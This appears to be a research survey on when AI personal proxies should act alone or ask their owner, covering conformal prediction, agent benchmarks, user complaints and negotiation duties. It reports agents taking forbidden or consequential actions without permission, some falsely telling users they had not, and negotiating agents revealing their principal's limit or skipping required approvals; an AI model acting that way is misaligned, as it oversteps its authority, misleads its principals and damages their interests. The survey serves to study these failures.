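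Ren and colleagues calibrated the system on 400 examples. They set the cut-off slightly stricter than the target required, so that the guarantee would hold with 99% probability for the examples they had.

In the test closest to a proxy's job, a robot arm sorted toy food by a simulated human's preferences, only some of which were in its prompt. The target was for 75% of the robot's plans to be right. Over 50 trials, 76% were right, compared with 41% when it never asked for help. But it asked for help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials.

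A worse score made the robot ask for help more often, as the theory predicts. On kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, GPT-3.5 was biased towards certain letters. It still met the target, but it needed help 86% of the time, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L, the model in the main tests.

Sorting food takes several steps, and errors accumulate. If a proxy books a flight, a hotel and a dinner, and each choice independently has a 90% chance of being right, all three are right only 73% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences and use the lowest confidence at any step as the sequence's confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that better calibration at each step doesn't guarantee calibration for the whole task.

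KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the human always answers correctly. If the woman in Lisbon answers one question in fifty incorrectly, a 10% limit on errors rises to at most 12%.

### Later uses in agents and digital twins

Vishwakarma and colleagues remove the options outside the prediction set and ask the model to choose again, which made it more accurate on multiple-choice questions and at choosing software tools. A proxy could do this before interrupting anyone, but the 90% guarantee would apply only to the shortened list, not to the model's choice from it.

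The size of the set can also help a proxy choose its questions. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that picks the question whose answer should leave the fewest options on average. In 20 Questions, this method guessed better and needed fewer questions than methods based on the model's raw probabilities. Its guarantee holds on average over sequences of questions, because there are too many possible sequences to calibrate each one.

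*AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to a digital twin. The system estimates 22 traits from a user's conversations. It divides scales such as extraversion into ranges and builds a set of plausible ranges for each trait, aiming to include the true one 90% of the time. In tests on social-media posts and personal essays with GPT-5.4, Qwen-3.6-Max and OLMo-3-7B, the sets included the true range 92.1% to 97.6% of the time and held 2.3 to 2.9 ranges on average. With sets of that size, a proxy that acts only when one range remains would often have to ask the user.

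The essay results also show that a system can meet its target while its confidence is badly off. With GPT-5.4, the sets contained the true value 94.4% of the time, but the calibration error was 0.214, down from 0.326 when the researchers simply asked the model for its estimates. Lin and colleagues calibrate separately by trait and by stage of the conversation, and use all the data when a group has too little. This pools data more crudely than partial adjustment does, and it doesn't adjust to the individual. The tests used existing texts, with no user study, and knowing someone's likely extraversion isn't enough to know whether she would join a panel.

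### Ninety per cent of what?

If the calibration answers come from many users, the 90% is an average across them. It could be 98% for five of every six users and 50% for the sixth, since (5 × 98 + 50)/6 = 90.

*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) describes a stronger requirement, conditional coverage, under which the rate must hold within each group as well as overall. For a proxy, each user would be a group and would have to supply her own calibration answers. A company can still use data pooled across users to correct the confidence values, and set aside, say, 19 of her answers to choose the cut-off. The guarantee then applies to her, and the other users' data affect only how often the proxy asks. The rate is still an average over her decisions, so 90% overall could mean 98% on invitations and 50% on purchases if one decision in six is a purchase.

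The guarantee also covers how often the set contains the person's choice, not how often the proxy is right when it acts alone. When there are only two options, a set that contains both can't miss, so every miss falls on a decision the proxy makes alone. Suppose the proxy faces 100 such decisions, acts on 40 and asks about 60. If the sets miss her choice ten times, the proxy is wrong on ten of the 40, or 25%. *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) shows the error rate rising in the same way in a two-class test with a target of 10%. KnowNo's limit applies to all decisions, including those where the human gave the answer, so a person can't use it to judge how far to trust what the proxy did on its own.

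The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a remedy in which the cut-off is computed only from cases the system would have selected. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) also studies guarantees that hold for selected cases. Humbert and colleagues update the cut-off only after selected decisions, which kept the error rate close to 10% in their test. *CORA* (2026) sets its limit directly on the share of harmful actions among those a phone agent carries out.

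The person can also check the proxy's solo decisions. If she reviews a random 29 of them and agrees with every one, she can be 95% confident that the error rate at that threshold is below 10%. For a limit of 1%, she would have to review 299 without finding a mistake.

The guarantee assumes that past and future decisions are alike. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with calibration questions from one academic subject and test questions from another, and warns that the guarantee can degrade sharply under such a mismatch. A score based on the models' internal states gave a better balance between errors and set size, but the paper doesn't claim that this score restores the guarantee.

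They also identify a minimum error rate that no cut-off can get below. If the model's list of options leaves out the right answer in 6% of cases, the error rate can't fall below about 6%. For example, the woman in Lisbon might want to suggest a colleague for the panel when the only options listed are accepting and declining. KnowNo's fifth option is meant for such cases.

A proxy can break the assumption even if the person never changes. It collects answers by asking the person about decisions it is unsure of, and these differ from the decisions it makes alone.

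### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption that the future resembles the past. Their method replaces the fixed error rate a with a working rate αₜ and adjusts it after every decision:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(a − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the person's choice and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. With a = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. A lower rate leads to larger sets and more questions. If the rate starts at 0.1, three misses in a row push it below zero. The proxy then keeps every option in the set and asks about at least the next seven decisions.

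Gibbs and Candès tested the method on predictions of how much share prices would fluctuate, with γ = 0.005. It stayed close to its 90% target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed error rate failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. They also prove that, however the data change, the average error rate over T decisions differs from a by no more than

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

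For a target of 10% and a starting rate of 0.1, the choice of step size has these effects:

| Step size | Misses in a row before the proxy asks about everything | Decisions that guarantee an average within 5 points of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 23 | 3,620 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 380 |

The larger step suits a person who makes few decisions, but it makes the working rate swing, so the proxy may alternate between asking too often and too rarely.

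*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the original because it holds only on average over the stream of decisions. A useless method that kept every option nine times out of ten, and none the tenth time, would satisfy it. The adjustment is also the same whatever caused the misses, so establishing that the proxy has drifted requires a separate test.

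The bigger problem for a proxy is that the formula requires checking after every decision whether the set contained the person's choice, and a proxy that acts alone usually doesn't learn what the person would have chosen. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025) describes a version for occasional feedback, which divides each step by the probability of receiving feedback. If the woman in Lisbon checks one decision in ten at random, each check moves the working rate ten times as far as it would if she checked every decision.

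Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) used a related method in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, where a robot arm learned from a human how to wipe a surface. When the human switched from straight strokes to zigzags, the robot asked for more help than a robot that relied on disagreement within an ensemble, and it learned the new pattern faster. They caution that their guarantee holds only in the long run, while robots are usually deployed for a limited time. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) similarly adjusts a cut-off on an agent's actions. Its guarantee also holds only in the long run, and only if the agent's training converges.

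*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies the case closest to a proxy's, in which the system either acts or asks and gets no feedback on whether its own actions were right. The method uses audit questions, which are decisions picked at random and put to the person however confident the proxy is. Each answer shows how every possible confidence cut-off would have performed on that decision. For T decisions, the paper recommends making a share of T^(−1/3) audit questions, which is 100 out of 1,000.

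The guarantee is very loose for one person. With eleven cut-offs to choose from, it allows coverage over 1,000 decisions to fall 41 percentage points short of the chosen level, and 10 of those points come from the audit questions, which count as misses. This is a worst case, and coverage in their experiments could be well above it. But guaranteeing a shortfall of no more than 10 points would take about 69,000 decisions, or 19 years at ten a day.

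## Do current agents ask at the right moments?

In most tests of whether language-model agents ask when they should, the model itself decides at each step whether to ask the user or go ahead, without a separate program that applies a threshold or builds a prediction set. Models go ahead too often in these tests. Yet when researchers show the same models several possible replies, the models usually pick a suitable one, so they seem to detect uncertainty more reliably than they act on it. Most of the tests use simulated users, and all the models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

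### Preferences the user hasn't mentioned

*ACCORD* (2026) covers 100 shopping tasks, in which an agent buys one product from a catalogue of 1.2 million, and 100 travel tasks, in which it makes two to four bookings. GPT-5.1 plays the user and follows rules about when to reveal each preference. There are four kinds:

- unstated: the user has the preference from the start but mentions it only if the agent asks, as with a shoe size;
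- flexible: the user would like it but can live without it, so an agent that misses it still gets partial credit;
- impossible: nothing on offer meets it, and the agent has to find out what the user would accept instead;
- triggered: the user forms it only on hearing of something new, such as running shoes with a carbon-fibre plate.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the five models. It met every preference in 26% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the travel tasks, and no model reached 30% under any set-up. This is a strict measure. A travel task has about 11 preferences, so an agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would meet them all only 31% of the time. Claude's average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, show better where it failed:

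| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Even the good scores don't prove that an agent asks well. DeepSeek-V3.2 sent the user no messages in at least half of the purchases it completed. It still scored 0.71 on unstated preferences, presumably because many products happened to suit the user.

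A bare yes-or-no question won't reveal a triggered preference. If the proxy asks the woman in Lisbon whether she wants to join the panel but doesn't mention that the organiser will stream it, she has no reason to say that she hates being filmed. The test may exaggerate this problem. Its simulated user reveals such a preference only when the agent names the exact feature, but a real person might ask whether the panel will be streamed.

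The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact scores probably don't describe the agents people use in late 2026.

### Preferences that may be out of date

A proxy with a long memory may have stored a preference that the person no longer has. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says that she prefers savoury food, later mentions exploring local bakeries, and finally says that she has come to enjoy something sweet. Her recorded preference is established at the start, becomes uncertain when she mentions the bakeries, and is revised at the end.

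To find out what an assistant should do in each state, the researchers showed people 500 dialogues in five languages and had three annotators choose the best reply to each. The choices were:

| What the reply mainly does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the recorded preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
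| Offers several options | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Changes course | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Annotators wanted the assistant to act on a settled preference and almost never on a doubtful one, but they disagreed about what it should do when a preference was doubtful. They were also judging other people's conversations, and people who have to answer the assistant's questions themselves may like them less.

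Dey and colleagues then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on about 25,000 turns of conversation with 250 simulated people. They counted a reply as acceptable if its main strategy was among those that annotators favoured in that state. On average, 83.1% of the models' replies were acceptable when the user's preference was established, 36.9% when it was uncertain and 47.9% when the user had revised it. GPT-5.4 did best in the two harder states, with 62% and 68%.

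Picking one of the five strategies at random would beat these averages in both harder states. Random choice would score 60% when the preference is uncertain, because three of the five strategies are acceptable, and 80% when it has been revised, because four are. The models scored lower because they kept acting on the old preference, which was the main strategy in 59% of replies in the uncertain state and 52% in the revised state.

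The scoring is harsh on replies that act on a recorded preference but also ask a question or offer an alternative. In the uncertain state, 91% of replies acted on the preference at least in part, and they often did one of these as well. This does little harm when a chat assistant suggests a restaurant and asks if the user still likes savoury food, but if a proxy has already accepted a dinner invitation, the question comes too late.

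### Tasks the agent shouldn't finish

An agent that always asks would score perfectly on a test made up only of doubtful cases. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 263 pairs of tasks that are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to carry out the second. For example, one request might give the date of a flight while the other leaves it out. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it carries out the sound task and refuses or asks about the faulty one. Agents that always act or always refuse score zero, and one that chooses at random would average at most 25%.

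The tasks run in simulated software, and no user replies to the agent's questions. The results for 17 models include these:

| Model | Sound task carried out | Faulty task stopped | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tie for first place but have opposite habits. Opus was the only model that did better on the faulty tasks than on the sound ones. Not all of its failures on sound tasks are needless questions, because an agent also loses the point if it attempts the required action and fails.

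Only some of the faults concern what the user wants; others include broken tools and documents that contradict each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 69.4% of pairs right when the instruction lacked a detail, but only 33.3% when it was ambiguous. The best result on ambiguous instructions was 53.3%, from GLM-5. A refusal earns as much credit as a question, although silently dropping an invitation affects the person very differently from asking about it.

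Under the rule for asking, a proxy needs more confidence to act without asking when a mistake would do more harm. The agents instead stopped slightly less often on faulty tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file (58.5%), than on those that only required a report (61.8%).

Some agents stopped too late. When the instructions for cancelling and rebooking a flight contradicted each other, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6% of runs on faulty tasks, the agent took the forbidden action and then told the user it had not. A false report like this is especially bad for someone who relies on the agent's account to decide what to check.

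The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have successors as of late 2026 that may do better, but progress within the tested families was uneven. GPT-5 got 49.6% of pairs right, GPT-5.1 got 40.6%, and GPT-5.5 got 52.5%. Across the 17 models, skill at completing a task barely predicted whether the model would stop on the faulty version.

### Noticing a doubt and acting anyway

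An agent might fail to ask because it doesn't notice the uncertainty or because it notices and acts anyway. Dey and colleagues separated these causes by giving the models four finished replies to choose from, two of them acceptable. In the uncertain state, the models chose an acceptable reply 82.4% of the time but wrote one only 36.9% of the time. When the researchers told them which strategy to use, they used it on 95% of turns, so they had no trouble with the writing itself.

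The researchers also examined the internal activations of four open-weight models. From these, a simple classifier could tell with 80.5% accuracy whether the preference was established, uncertain or revised, compared with 33.3% for guessing. But removing or amplifying that signal made almost no difference to how often the models chose an acceptable strategy, so their choice of reply didn't seem to depend on it.

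In Liu and colleagues' test, some tasks had faults that appeared only while the agent was working, such as two records that disagreed. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, a tool had already shown the agent the problem, and the agent continued anyway.

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) compared twelve models' stated confidence with their decision to act, in a test without users or personal preferences. The models were asked whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. They could give a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody can know. They gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% of the time when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators. Yet the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only slightly, from 4.7 to 7.7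 points.

The content of the panel seemed not to matter. In a related experiment with 24 cases, the models gave a probability 37.6% of the time with a real panel, 36.8% with one whose figures were all invented, and 24.5% with a much shorter one. A proxy that reads two years of correspondence before answering an invitation might likewise become more ready to act because it has read a lot, rather than because it has learned what the person thinks of such invitations. Nobody has shown this for personal data, though.

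Aggarwal's headline figure of 54.0% counts any probability as a commitment, even 52%, which is only a small error for a coin toss. If only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% count, the figure falls to 7.5%. The models also varied widely. On similar questions about cryptocurrencies, sport and weather, two OpenAI models always gave a probability and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Aggarwal also tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are newer than the models in the other tests, and both often answered.

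In a test of six open-weight models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, the models' own decisions to answer or decline were right 67.9% of the time. A program that ignored these decisions, and answered only when the model's reported confidence exceeded chance by a large enough margin, was right 83.7% of the time. The comparison favors the program because the program used the cut-off that worked best and every web search by a model counted as a mistake. Excluding searches, the models were right 73.9% of the time. The results still suggest that a proxy's designers should have the model report its confidence and let ordinary software decide whether it is high enough to act.

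### What users report

Real users also complain more about agents that don't ask than about agents that ask too much. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. Using GPT-5.1, they identified 6,623 cases, in 4,367 posts, where an agent carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect. The agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without permission in 276 of these cases (4.2%), and asked when it should have gone ahead in 81 (1.2%). One user complained that GitHub Copilot hadn't stopped to ask when a human colleague would have.

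These percentages are shares of complaints, not error rates, because nobody knows how many tasks the posters gave their agents or how often the agents asked at the right time. The posts also come mainly from programmers, whose agents edit code rather than answer invitations. The search missed some failures too. In a check against human judgments on 95 posts, GPT-5.1 found about two thirds of them, and it may have missed a larger share in the full collection, because most of the 95 were posts it had already flagged.

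What people choose to post distorts the ratio of 276 to 81 as well. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of agents about the kinds of failure they had found. They rated needless questions 1.93 out of 5 for severity on average, one of the lowest ratings, so few people would post about them. Users considered failing to ask for permission serious but hard to notice, so people are more likely to post about it when they notice it, but they often may not. Across all 23 kinds of failure, the number of reports on Reddit was practically uncorrelated with the share of surveyed users who had experienced them (0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1). The posts are therefore good evidence that both mistakes happen, but only weak evidence about which is more common.

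People may also judge an agent harshly for going too far, even when it gets the task right. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of initiative: preparing something without showing it, suggesting it, and carrying it out without further confirmation. In a scenario study with 30 participants, trust fell sharply after the agent chose the wrong level once, even though the outcome was correct. Returning to the right level didn't always restore it. If this holds in real use, a proxy that accepts an invitation without asking can lose its owner's trust, even if she would have accepted it herself.

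The same participants disliked being interrupted. They often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted it if the agent worked while they were away, even if they had to correct the result. This suits a proxy that drafts replies overnight and shows them to the person in the morning, as long as no offer expires before then.

### Telling an agent to think about its uncertainty

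The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt, but this can make agents ask more questions without asking the ones that reveal what the user wants. In a second version of its test, *ACCORD* made each agent state before every step whether it had a doubt to raise with the user. This hurt the weaker models. Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that it used up its message allowance, and its completion rate on the travel tasks fell from 95.7% to 22.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 100% to 57%. The GPT and Claude models finished about as many tasks as before, and their overall scores changed by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent more messages on the travel tasks, 7.5 on average instead of 4.5, but its score rose only from 0.810 to 0.816.

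Dey and colleagues tried five remedies that needed no training. They explained the strategies to the models, supplied a structured history of the user's preferences, had the models reason step by step, showed them worked examples, and selected the best of five replies. None worked in all three states. The worked examples raised the share of acceptable replies by 4.7 points when the user had revised a preference but lowered it by 3.4 when the preference was established. The prompts tended to make the models more cautious about everything, which moves the threshold without helping the proxy distinguish when it should ask.

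In Aggarwal's test, a one-paragraph instruction to classify each question as knowable or unknowable before acting cut the share of unpredictable questions the models answered from 54.0% to 10.2%, with no measurable loss on answerable ones. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%. The task was easier than a proxy's in two ways. The models already recognised that share prices are unpredictable, and declining was one of three options they were given, whereas an agent in the middle of booking a trip has to come up with its own question for the user.

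### Stating what a mistake costs

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tell the model what each outcome is worth. In their main set-up, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. A model that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer when

p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 0.7

This is another form of the threshold for asking, in which the reward for abstaining replaces the burden of an interruption. The prompt also requires the model to state its confidence and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

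Zong and colleagues tested the method on factual questions, with small or older models. Without the method, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53.3% of those wrong. With it, the model answered 56% and got 35.5% of those wrong. The researchers then made the model guess the answers it had withheld, and found that it had withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right.

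Each part of the prompt contributed. Without the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions and made more errors. Without the request for a confidence figure, it answered only 25%. But a simple program did slightly better than the full prompt, with 32.3% wrong, by ranking GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and releasing the same number of them. For the other two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the prompt did better than the ranking.

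The models didn't use the payoffs to calculate whether to answer. In a version without the five principles, the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, so GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was more than 99.4% sure. It withheld 47.4% of its wrong answers, compared with 48.1% before. When the researchers instead raised the reward for abstaining to 40 points, abstaining would always have scored higher than answering, yet the model still gave about two thirds of the answers it knew.

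A proxy needs a very different confidence threshold for a 400-euro flight than for a sales webinar. On this evidence, stating the price in the prompt may not be enough to change its behaviour, which is another reason to let a program compare the proxy's confidence with the threshold. These experiments don't settle whether stated costs affect larger and newer models more.

### Training agents to ask

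Training can change a model's own choice of when to ask. Dey and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many replies and learns to produce more like the high-scoring ones. They trained four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on simulated conversations. Part of the score averaged three marks: whether the strategy suited the state of the preference, whether a simulated user accepted the reply, and how good the reply was. This alone raised the share of acceptable strategies from 48.0% to 55.5% in conversations with people not included in training.

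The researchers then added a term aimed at the gap between what the model registers and what it does:

reward = (S + A + R)/3 − 0.1 × KL(P ‖ Q)

S, A and R are the three marks. P is the mix of strategies that a classifier reads from the model's internal activations as the model begins to reply, and Q is the mix that human annotators preferred in that state. KL measures how far apart the two distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. When the model is about to act on an uncertain preference, P is far from Q and the reward falls. With this term, the share of acceptable strategies rose to 65.5%. The simulated user's acceptance rate rose less, from 43.5% to 48.0%.

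Several other methods train agents on simulated users. CollabLLM rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation, and UserRL trains a model first on examples and then with reinforcement learning in several simulated environments. *ACCORD* describes both as earlier work but doesn't test them, so it's unclear whether they would help with impossible or triggered preferences, the hardest kinds for most of the models it tested.

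Aggarwal trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, to decline unknowable questions, using 540 invented cases mostly about dice, coins and timers. The model then declined or searched in all 40 share-price cases and still answered the questions that the data could settle. But the training often stopped working when the reply format left no room for reasoning before the decision, and one model trained on a slightly smaller set of cases answered all 48 unknowable questions in a test. A proxy that has to return only "accept" or "decline" to a calendar program uses this kind of format.

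Training on simulated approval has a further weakness if the simulator doesn't penalize what real people object to. Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of models and agent software with simulated users over several days, and had language models rate how much each agent deserved the user's trust. The ratings depended mostly on how well the agent did the task and only slightly on whether it had gone further than the user wanted, which mattered a great deal to the human participants. An agent trained on such ratings could become very good at tasks like booking dinners without learning to ask first.

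## Whom should an unsure proxy tell, and how?

The best way for a proxy to word its doubt depends on who will read it. The person it represents can correct its guess. A counterparty, which is anyone the proxy deals with on the person's behalf, needs to know what it can rely on, but may also use the doubt to its own advantage in bargaining. If the person can no longer answer, the proxy's report goes to a relative or a doctor, who may never find out whether it was right.

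### Three ways to tell the person

Suppose the proxy in Lisbon is 75% sure that its owner would accept a dinner invitation. It could tell her so in three ways:

- a percentage: "There is a 75% chance that you would accept";
- a verbal hedge: "You would probably accept";
- a statement of evidence: "You have had two invitations like this and accepted both."

The percentage is the only one she can compare with a threshold or check against her own answers over time. But she can't tell from it why the proxy is unsure. The two versions of the proxy described earlier would both report 75%, though one had seen 2 invitations and the other 78. A hedge such as "probably" is easier to read but even less informative, since one reader may take it to mean 60% and another 90%.

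She can tell the two versions apart by the evidence the proxy gives. "You accepted both" shows her that the proxy has little data about her and dinners, so she can tell it more. If it says "You accepted 59 of 78", she can see that it has plenty of data and that her own choices vary.

An and colleagues prefer that home assistants state their evidence rather than a confidence score such as 72%. An assistant might mention that the user accepted the same suggestion on the last three workdays, that it has never observed what the user wants when guests are present, or that it is relying mostly on data from other users. The user could then reply with a short correction, such as "only when I am alone". This tells the assistant when the user wants the suggestion, whereas a plain refusal would show only that it was wrong this time.

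Evidence can also mislead when it is true, as "You accepted the last three" would if she had declined the ten before them. A language model can also write a convincing reason that played no part in its prediction. If ordinary software counted the similar cases in her record and reported them all, here 3 acceptances in 13, the statement would at least be true and complete.

### Whether to show her the proxy's guess

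An and colleagues warn that showing uncertainty or explaining a suggestion doesn't automatically lead people to trust it the right amount, and can make them follow wrong suggestions more often. They cite three studies from 2021 and 2022. In one, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi, Koster and colleagues had people judge wildlife conservation data with help from a system that deferred to them when its own predictions were unreliable. The researchers varied whether people saw the system's prediction and whether they were told that it had deferred. Telling people about the deferral while hiding the prediction made their judgments significantly more accurate.

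Showing the proxy's guess with its question can do harm. In the earlier example of ten invitations, asking about the five uncertain ones prevented two of three wrong answers. If she approves the guess that comes with each question, those two wrong answers go out anyway. A proxy that defers when it is unsure shows her its guesses mainly when they are least reliable.

This effect is harder to notice with a proxy than with wildlife data. An experimenter can look up which animal a photograph shows, but there is no separate right answer against which to check a person's reply to an invitation. If a suggestion sways her, the record will show only that she and the proxy agreed. For decisions that matter, the proxy could therefore give her the facts about the event and leave the answer blank. Answering this way takes her more effort than pressing "approve", so for a sales webinar the suggestion may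 be worth the risk of swaying her.

It is an open question whether a statement of evidence protects her better than a percentage. An and colleagues propose such statements but don't test them, and people might find "you accepted the last three" even more persuasive than a number.

### When requests become too frequent

Little evidence exists on how frequent requests from personal agents affect people. Meta, which made the claim about reflexive approval, sells such an agent. Oh and colleagues' participants disliked interruptions, but Mittal and colleagues' users considered needless questions a minor failure. Even mild annoyance may cause serious harm, though, if annoyed people stop reading what they approve.

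The rule for asking can show how much of this a proxy can tolerate. Let f be the share of requests that she approves without reading. When she reads a request, she gives a mistaken answer 2% of the time. When she doesn't, she is wrong as often as the proxy is, so

e = 0.02(1 − f) + f(1 − p)

For a dinner where a mistake costs 40 euros, an interruption costs 2, and the proxy is 75% confident, acting alone has an expected loss of 10 euros. The loss from asking depends on f:

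| Share approved without reading | Expected loss from asking |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.80 |
| 50% | 7.40 |
| 80% | 10.16 |
| 100% | 12.00 |

Asking is worthwhile until she approves about 78% of requests without reading them. But needless questions can make useful ones less effective. If a run of questions about webinars leads her to approve 10% of later requests unread, each request about a dinner like this one costs her 0.92 euros more. Over ten such dinners, that adds up to 9.20 euros, on top of the cost of the webinar interruptions.

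An and colleagues suggest that users limit the number of questions, postpone them, or name situations in which the assistant must not interrupt. They also want the assistant to remember which questions the user has already answered, and to repeat one only if there is evidence that the preference has changed. If the limit is three questions a day, the proxy should ask the three that would reduce the expected loss most, which are often not the ones whose answers it is least sure of.

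When a decision affects other people too, the proxy has to work out whose answer is missing. If the dinner invitation includes her husband and the proxy doesn't know what he wants, it would ask him under An and colleagues' approach. If it knows that she wants to go and he doesn't, more questions about preferences won't help, and it should tell them that they disagree. An and colleagues warn that a shared assistant may otherwise treat the person it observes most often as speaking for the whole household.

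### What the counterparty can rely on

If the proxy tells the organiser in San Francisco that its owner would be delighted to join the panel, the organiser may print her name and turn other speakers away. If she then wakes up and withdraws, the organiser loses a speaker and she loses some goodwill. The proxy's statement would also be false, because she hasn't seen the invitation. The proxy could instead identify itself as an automated assistant, ask the organiser to hold the place, and say that she will confirm by noon. The organiser can then decide how much to risk on a provisional answer.

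Marking terms as confirmed or unconfirmed could also help the banks that can't tell a customer's instruction from an agent's misunderstanding. The banks would still need a way to verify the marks, since a faulty agent could mark any term as confirmed.

In a negotiation, the mark can give something away. Suppose the woman in Lisbon is selling a bicycle. Her proxy may accept 350 euros or more without asking, must ask her about offers between 300 and 350, and must refuse anything lower. A buyer offers 320. The proxy's possible replies reveal different amounts:

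| Reply | What the buyer can infer |
|---|---|
| "She accepts." | nothing about her limit, but the reply claims consent she hasn't given |
| "I have to ask her about 320." | 320 isn't below her minimum, or the proxy would have refused |
| "She won't go below 300." | her exact minimum |
| "No price is final until she confirms it." | nothing, if the proxy writes this after every offer |

The last reply is honest and reveals nothing, but only if the proxy also uses it for offers of 290 and 400. The drawback is that the proxy has permission to accept 400 immediately, and a buyer who has to wait for confirmation may find another bicycle.

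### Duties in a negotiation

Human agents face the same conflict, and the law has long set out what they owe the people they represent. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, takes five duties from American agency law and builds a test around them, SovereignNegotiation-Bench:

- loyalty: never agree to terms worse than the person's current limit;
- authority: take binding steps only with permission, and ask before going beyond it;
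- confidentiality: don't reveal the person's limit, bargaining weaknesses or sensitive facts;
- candour: make no false claims on the person's behalf;
- diligence: pursue the available remedies when the other side stonewalls.

Marking unconfirmed terms serves candour and authority, and the table shows how it can breach confidentiality.

The benchmark runs each of 252 situations, such as refund disputes, medical bills and private sales, with seven different counterparty tactics. As with the bicycle, the agent can accept good offers without asking but must ask about middling ones. A simulated person answers the agent's questions and, in 30% of the situations, raises the minimum partway through. The counterparty follows a script in which it improves its offers towards a hidden maximum, but once the agent reveals the person's limit, it offers exactly that and goes no further.

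The score for a deal is its normalised surplus,

(v − r) / (v* − r)

where v is the value of the deal, r is the person's limit, and v* is the best deal that an agent keeping its duties could reach. If 400 euros is the best possible price for the bicycle, selling it at 370 scores 0.70 and selling it at 300 scores 0.

A rule-based program that shared useful evidence, asked when required and revealed nothing private averaged a surplus of 0.70. Adding only a sentence that stated the person's limit reduced this to 0.00. The effect was smaller for language models because they bargained worse to begin with. Liu added such a sentence to the first messages of two small models. Their surplus fell by about 0.3 in the cases where they reached a deal both with and without the sentence and hadn't already revealed the limit themselves.

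Liu then tested 17 open-weight models. "Faithful success" means that the agent reached the right outcome and broke none of the first three duties:

| Agent | Faithful success | Revealed the limit | Acted without a required approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 2% | 10% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 40% | 48% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 18% | 13% |
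| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 80% | 20% |

Granite almost always asked the person when it had to, yet it told the counterparty the person's limit in nearly half of its negotiations. Asking when required is evidently a separate skill from keeping the limit private. Across all the models, 48% of the agreements broke at least one of the three duties, so a user who checks only whether the agent closed the deal would miss many violations. When the person had raised the minimum, 13% of the later agreements met the old minimum but not the new one.

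The script is harsher than most real opponents. As Liu notes, current language models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned, so the loss from revealing it would usually be smaller than in the benchmark. The benchmark may also miss some harm, because it doesn't count limits that leak through paraphrase or through the pattern of offers. It includes no frontier models behind commercial interfaces, which may do better.

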